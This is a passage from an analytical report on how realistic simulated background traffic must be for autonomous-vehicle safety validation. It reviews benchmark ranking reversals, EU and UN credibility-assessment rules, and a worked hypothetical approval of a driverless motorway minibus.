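Many of the collisions in replay were surely false alarms like the one in the example. But some may have been collisions that real drivers would also have failed to prevent, and Baidu had trained its reactive road users with a heavy penalty for colliding. Baidu can also make these road users more or less aggressive. In a set of crowded scenes, the rate of collisions with the vehicle under test rose from 2.1 per cent at the most conservative setting to 15.6 per cent at the most aggressive. A tester cannot use the realism score of 0.7502 that Baidu reports on its own data to choose the right setting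 for a new manoeuvre.

### Rankings of driving software

Errors in the background traffic may cancel out when a developer only wants to know which of two driving programs is safer. Researchers have examined this mostly on nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded city driving that combines safety, progress and comfort into one score. *Driving is a Game* (2025), for example, tests driving programs on nuPlan in replayed traffic, among IDM drivers and among road users simulated by SMART.

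The programs do not all respond in the same way. *CaRL* (2025) reports that one called Diffusion Planner scored 90 in replayed traffic and 83 among IDM drivers, while its own program barely changed, from 91.3 to 90.6. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM drivers with learned ones, and on a set of difficult scenes the order reversed:

| | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
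| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| Recorded human drive | 68.80 | 85.85 |

The last row counts in favour of the learned traffic. The human drive worked well on the real road, so its very poor score among IDM drivers is suspicious. However, road users trained to behave like those in the recordings will suit the recorded drive, and probably also a program trained to imitate such drives.

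Part of the reversal may also come from nuPlan's score. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) points out that some components of the score reward staying close to the recorded human path. When traffic reacts more, that path becomes harder to follow, and a program loses points for leaving it even if it drives well. The paper also cites Hagedorn and colleagues (2025), who also found that learned traffic changed the rankings and that IDM traffic made programs look better than they were.

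The choice of background traffic can change which program ranks first, but these comparisons do not show that a higher realism score leads to a more accurate ranking, because the programs are research software with no crash records to check the rankings against. A direct test would need several systems with known crash rates, run among simulated road users with different realism scores.

### Evidence from outside the simulator

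Developers can reply that simulated traffic is only part of their evidence for safety. They can also reconstruct real crashes with their software in place of one of the drivers, stage emergencies on a closed course, and count crashes on public roads. None of these methods requires a simulator that matches traffic counts, so much of the evidence would still hold if the simulator were badly calibrated.

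This reply is strong where it rests on road crashes. *Apollo World* puts the distance driven by Baidu's fleets at more than 390 million km by October 2026. At Michigan's rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 730 crashes over that distance. That is plenty to compare overall crash rates, if the roads and crash reporting are similar.

The other two kinds of evidence, reconstructed crashes and closed-course tests, are more limited. Reconstructing a crash has the same problem as the braking example, because someone has to decide how the other driver would have reacted to the new software. A closed-course test avoids this problem by fixing what the other road user does, but like the Michigan group's competence test, it cannot produce a crash rate.

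Crash records also describe only software that has already been driven on the road. At the human crash rate, a fleet would have only about three crashes in the first million miles after a major update, too few to show whether the new version is better or worse. Developers therefore have a reason to use simulation, and Montali and colleagues, all Waymo employees, name safety validation among realistic simulated road users as one of its most promising uses.

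## What European and UN rules require before simulation counts as evidence

A manufacturer that wants to use simulation to get a driverless vehicle approved in the European Union must first show, in a credibility assessment, that the simulator is trustworthy. The EU rules set no numerical threshold for how closely a simulation must match reality, and they contain little guidance on the behaviour of other road users. A motorway simulator that matches only traffic counts should still fail the assessment, because the manufacturer has to validate the simulator for its intended use.

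### Rules in force and rules on the way

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, in force since September 2022, governs type-approval, in which a public authority certifies a vehicle model before it goes on sale. It applies to fully automated vehicles that operate within a predefined area, drive a predefined route between fixed points, or park themselves. It does not cover private cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

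*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the part on simulation unchanged. It adds requirements for self-parking vehicles, as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type.

The UN has two new texts because countries belong to two different agreements on vehicle rules. Its vehicle forum voted for both on 24 June 2026 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which takes effect in a country only once that country writes it into national law. The other is a UN Regulation, under which countries recognise each other's approvals.

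As of early December 2026, the UN Regulation is not yet legally adopted or in force, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months. It takes effect on the day of adoption, which cannot be before the end of January 2027.

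Both UN texts build on earlier guidance called the New Assessment/Test Method, which combines simulation with track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a July 2024 proposal to turn the UN's safety guidelines into provisions on the credibility of virtual testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a further proposal, from two weeks before the 2026 vote, that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, also has an annex on the credibility of simulation.

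### The EU assessment step by step

The EU rules require the manufacturer to compile a "simulation handbook" that covers the following points:

1. **Purpose and scope:** State what the simulation is meant to show. List the scenarios used to validate it, with the limits of their parameters, and explain why the remaining differences from reality are acceptable for that purpose.
2. **Records and staff:** Store every version of the software used for approval, make each result traceable to its settings, and show that the people running the simulations are competent.
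3. **Data:** Document the data and the calibration procedure. Show that the data cover everything the simulator is supposed to represent, and consider how noise, gaps in coverage and sampling rates affect the fitted parameters.
4. **Verification:** Check the code for errors, estimate numerical errors such as those due to the time step, and search the range of inputs for combinations that produce unstable or unrealistic behaviour.
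5. **Sensitivity analysis:** Vary the parameters to find out which of them affect the results most, and calibrate those with robust methods.
6. **Validation:** Choose measures, such as speeds, time to collision or the moment when braking begins. Set a threshold for each one and show that the simulation meets it when compared with the real world.
7. **Uncertainty:** Estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, calculate its combined effect on the results, and add safety margins where necessary.

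The authority then assesses the handbook. It may also run physical tests of the complete set of tools, but it doesn't have to.

How thorough the credibility assessment must be depends on how badly people could be hurt if the simulation is wrong and on how much the simulation influences the vehicle's design or approval. A tool that a developer uses only to look for bugs may not need one.

An authority cannot approve a vehicle on simulation alone. It has to conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they are relevant to where the vehicle will drive. In one, the vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. In others, a vehicle cuts in at various distances and speeds, or the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary obstacle.

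### Numbers for the vehicle but not for the simulator

The physical tests include several numerical criteria. Besides the 6 m/s² figure, for example, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. For the simulator, however, the manufacturer proposes its own measures and thresholds and must justify them.

Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the European Commission's voluntary guidance, that virtual testing takes too many forms for common thresholds to make sense. They offer rating scales instead, several from a NASA standard. For example, a manufacturer can score its validation from 0 to 4 based on how many of the simulator's outputs agree with reality and how similar the real test conditions were to the intended use. The scales help an assessor compare the quality of the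 evidence, but someone still has to decide what counts as agreement.

The UN texts take a similar approach. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the texts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring on the road.

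### Sensors, vehicle dynamics and other road users

The EU rules distinguish open-loop tests, which replay recorded traffic, from closed-loop tests, in which simulated traffic reacts. They also list "road user interaction" as an example of something a manufacturer could choose to validate, but they give no method for doing so.

The guidance is much more specific about hardware. Ciuffo and colleagues list test charts for camera colour, sharpness and lens flare, and give formulas for comparing simulated lidar and radar detections with real ones. For vehicle dynamics, they recommend steering and braking manoeuvres and four international standards. They give no example for the behaviour of background traffic.

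They do recommend validating the complete set of tools, first by replaying a recorded drive and then with the automated system in control. This could expose unrealistic simulated road users if the real drive takes place in ordinary traffic. On a test track it probably would not, because the other vehicles there follow a script that the simulation only has to copy.

One of the rating scales is also poorly suited to traffic models. It gives the lowest grade to models that only fit experimental data and the highest to models based on physics, because physical laws still hold outside the conditions used for calibration. This makes sense for brakes, but no comparable physical laws describe when a driver looks at a phone or accepts a short gap. The IDM and a neural network trained on recorded drivers would therefore both score poorly, and the grade would not help an assessor choose between them.

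### An imagined submission

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a driverless minibus on a fixed motorway route between an airport and a city. It runs the real driving software in a simulation of the route, and it has compared the sensor and vehicle models with track tests. It tuned the simulated human drivers until hourly traffic flows matched counts from road detectors, then checked the simulated flows against another month's counts.

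In 100,000 simulated kilometres, the minibus never hit a car that cut in or a vehicle at the back of a queue. The manufacturer offers this as evidence that the minibus handles both situations safely. The table shows how the authority would judge the submission if it applied the EU requirements strictly.

| Requirement | What the manufacturer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | stated the claim, but gave no range of cut-in gaps or speeds | partly met |
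| Records and staff | stored all versions, settings and data; trained its staff | met |
| Data | used only vehicle counts for the simulated drivers | not met |
| Verification | checked the code, but not whether simulated cars brake impossibly hard | partly met |
| Sensitivity analysis | tested how driver parameters affect flow, but not close encounters | not met |
| Validation of sensors and vehicle | compared both with track tests | met |
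| Validation of other road users | compared flows only | not met |
| Uncertainty | used a single set of driver parameters | not met |

Vehicle counts don't meet the data requirement because they contain no information about how drivers cut in. Suppose the minibus is doing 25 m/s (90 km/h) when a car moves in ahead at the same speed and immediately brakes at 6 m/s². The minibus starts braking equally hard half a second later, so it needs a gap of 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 m to avoid a collision. If simulated drivers always leave at least 15 m, the minibus stops in time in every simulation, but if some real drivers leave only 10 m, it will hit their cars at a relative speed of 3 m/s.

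If the minibus has a clear view of a stationary queue, the outcome depends mostly on its sensors and brakes. It travels 12.5 m before it starts braking and another 52 m before it stops, about 65 m in total. The manufacturer has validated the models used to predict whether it can stop in that distance.

But if a car ahead hides the queue and then swerves away, the outcome also depends on when that driver swerves. If the driver swerves 80 m before the queue, the minibus stops with 15 m to spare, but if the driver waits until 50 m, the minibus hits the queue at 13 m/s. The simulation may also contain too few queues to test this, since on Interstate 24 the simulator that best matched traffic flow did not reproduce the congestion.

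The requirements on uncertainty could reveal the problem even without new data. Where calibration cannot determine an important parameter, the manufacturer has to give a range or a probability distribution for it. On Interstate 24, the simulated drivers fitted to speed kept about twice the gap of those fitted to flow, so cars would have to fit into much smaller gaps in the simulation fitted to flow. The manufacturer could run the minibus among both kinds of drivers to see how much its result depends on which data they were fitted to. The EU rules also call for comparing different types of model where possible, which here could mean repeating the test with simulated road users whose behavior is learned from data.

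An authority might still accept the submission. The manufacturer can argue that the rules let it validate "one or more" parts of the simulation, and that it has validated the sensors and the vehicle. The case for rejecting it is stronger, because the rules define validation by the intended use and require data that cover every function the simulator is meant to represent. But an assessor who worked only from the examples in the guidance could examine the cameras and brakes thoroughly without checking how simulated drivers change lanes.

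To fix the submission, the manufacturer could film cut-ins along the route and compare their gaps, closing speeds and the braking that follows with those in the simulation. It would also need to check individual vehicles for impossible movements, as Xyntarakis and colleagues did, and repeat the test with several plausible sets of drivers.

### A narrower claim that needs less realistic traffic

The manufacturer could instead drop the calibrated traffic and simulate cut-ins one by one, at every combination of gap, speed and braking that could reasonably occur. The EU rules recommend not limiting critical scenarios to values already observed. The results would show which cut-ins the minibus can handle, whether or not they are common on the route.

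However, this approach, like the Michigan group's competence test, would not show how often the minibus will crash. That rate matters because the EU rules define unreasonable risk by comparison with manually driven vehicles in similar service. Their example limit is one death per 10 million hours of operation, or 900 million km at 90 km/h. A manufacturer cannot drive this far before approval, so it may well use simulation to estimate the risk, which again requires realistic traffic.

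Monitoring after sale is a partial safeguard. Manufacturers must report serious collisions without delay and show every year that the vehicle's record is consistent with the pre-approval assessment. But a fleet of 1,500 minibuses, each driving ten hours a day, would drive about 5.5 million hours in a year. The expected number of deaths would be 0.55 at the suggested limit and 1.1 at twice that limit, so a year of fatality data would hardly be enough to distinguish the two rates. Minor collisions and emergency manoeuvres are more frequent and would reveal a wrong prediction sooner.

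### The United States and the United Kingdom

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no authority has to accept or reject a simulation before a vehicle goes on sale. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, notes that the road safety agency NHTSA relies on enforcement and defect investigations once vehicles are on the road. If the minibus manufacturer sold its vehicle in the US, regulators might not examine its simulator until something went wrong.

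The UN's Global Technical Regulation could change this, but only if the United States incorporates it into national rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for comments on the draft in January and explains that a country may decline to adopt such a regulation if it gives the UN its reasons. NHTSA also lists verifying and validating simulation models among its research topics.

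The United Kingdom has kept general EU conditions for virtual testing in type-approval. *Conditions for the use of virtual testing methods* requires the manufacturer to supply a mathematical model and document its purpose, boundary conditions, load assumptions and calculations. These requirements suit strength tests of vehicle parts but don't help an assessor judge simulated drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate authorisation scheme for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain.

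The UK is also working with the European Commission on a proposal, based on the new UN Regulation, to let manufacturers replace physical tests with virtual ones under other UN rules. A workshop summary on GlobalAutoRegs lists unresolved issues, including levels of credibility, safety margins and the qualifications authorities need.

### How much to leave to judgement

Consumer Reports criticised the draft UN rules for requiring an automated vehicle to be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" without setting objective criteria for measuring this. It also warned that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. The comments concern the whole framework and how the US might use it, but the same objection applies to simulation, because a manufacturer that chooses its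 own criteria can choose ones its simulator already meets.

Differences between authorities make this more serious. The 2026 EU amendment, for example, leaves the pass/fail criteria for self-parking vehicles to each approval authority, so the criteria may differ. Under the UN Regulation, other countries would have to rely on the judgement of the authority that granted the approval. In January, Switzerland asked whether the powers in one paragraph of the draft would extend to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The UK representative replied that only the authorities that grant the approval would have those powers.

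The case for flexibility is that a fixed threshold could easily be wrong. A simulator for a parking garage and one for a motorway need different tests, and a threshold strict enough for both might rule out useful tools. Ciuffo and colleagues add that validation data are hard to obtain and represent only some conditions, which is why the EU rules also cover the code, the data and the people behind a simulation. A poor threshold can also stay in use for a long time, as the 2004 acceptance targets for traffic models have.

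These are good reasons not to set one number for all simulators, but they don't justify leaving the choice of measure so open. Regulators could require any manufacturer that relies on simulated cut-ins to compare the gaps and closing speeds in them with recorded ones, and still let the manufacturer argue for a suitable tolerance. The minibus submission would then fail no matter which authority assessed it.

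Such a requirement may be easiest to add to the guidance, at least as a recommendation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes the guidance on the UN rules as a draft that experts planned to restructure and refine for a September meeting. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, treats the rules themselves as a starting point that will need refinement as the technology matures.
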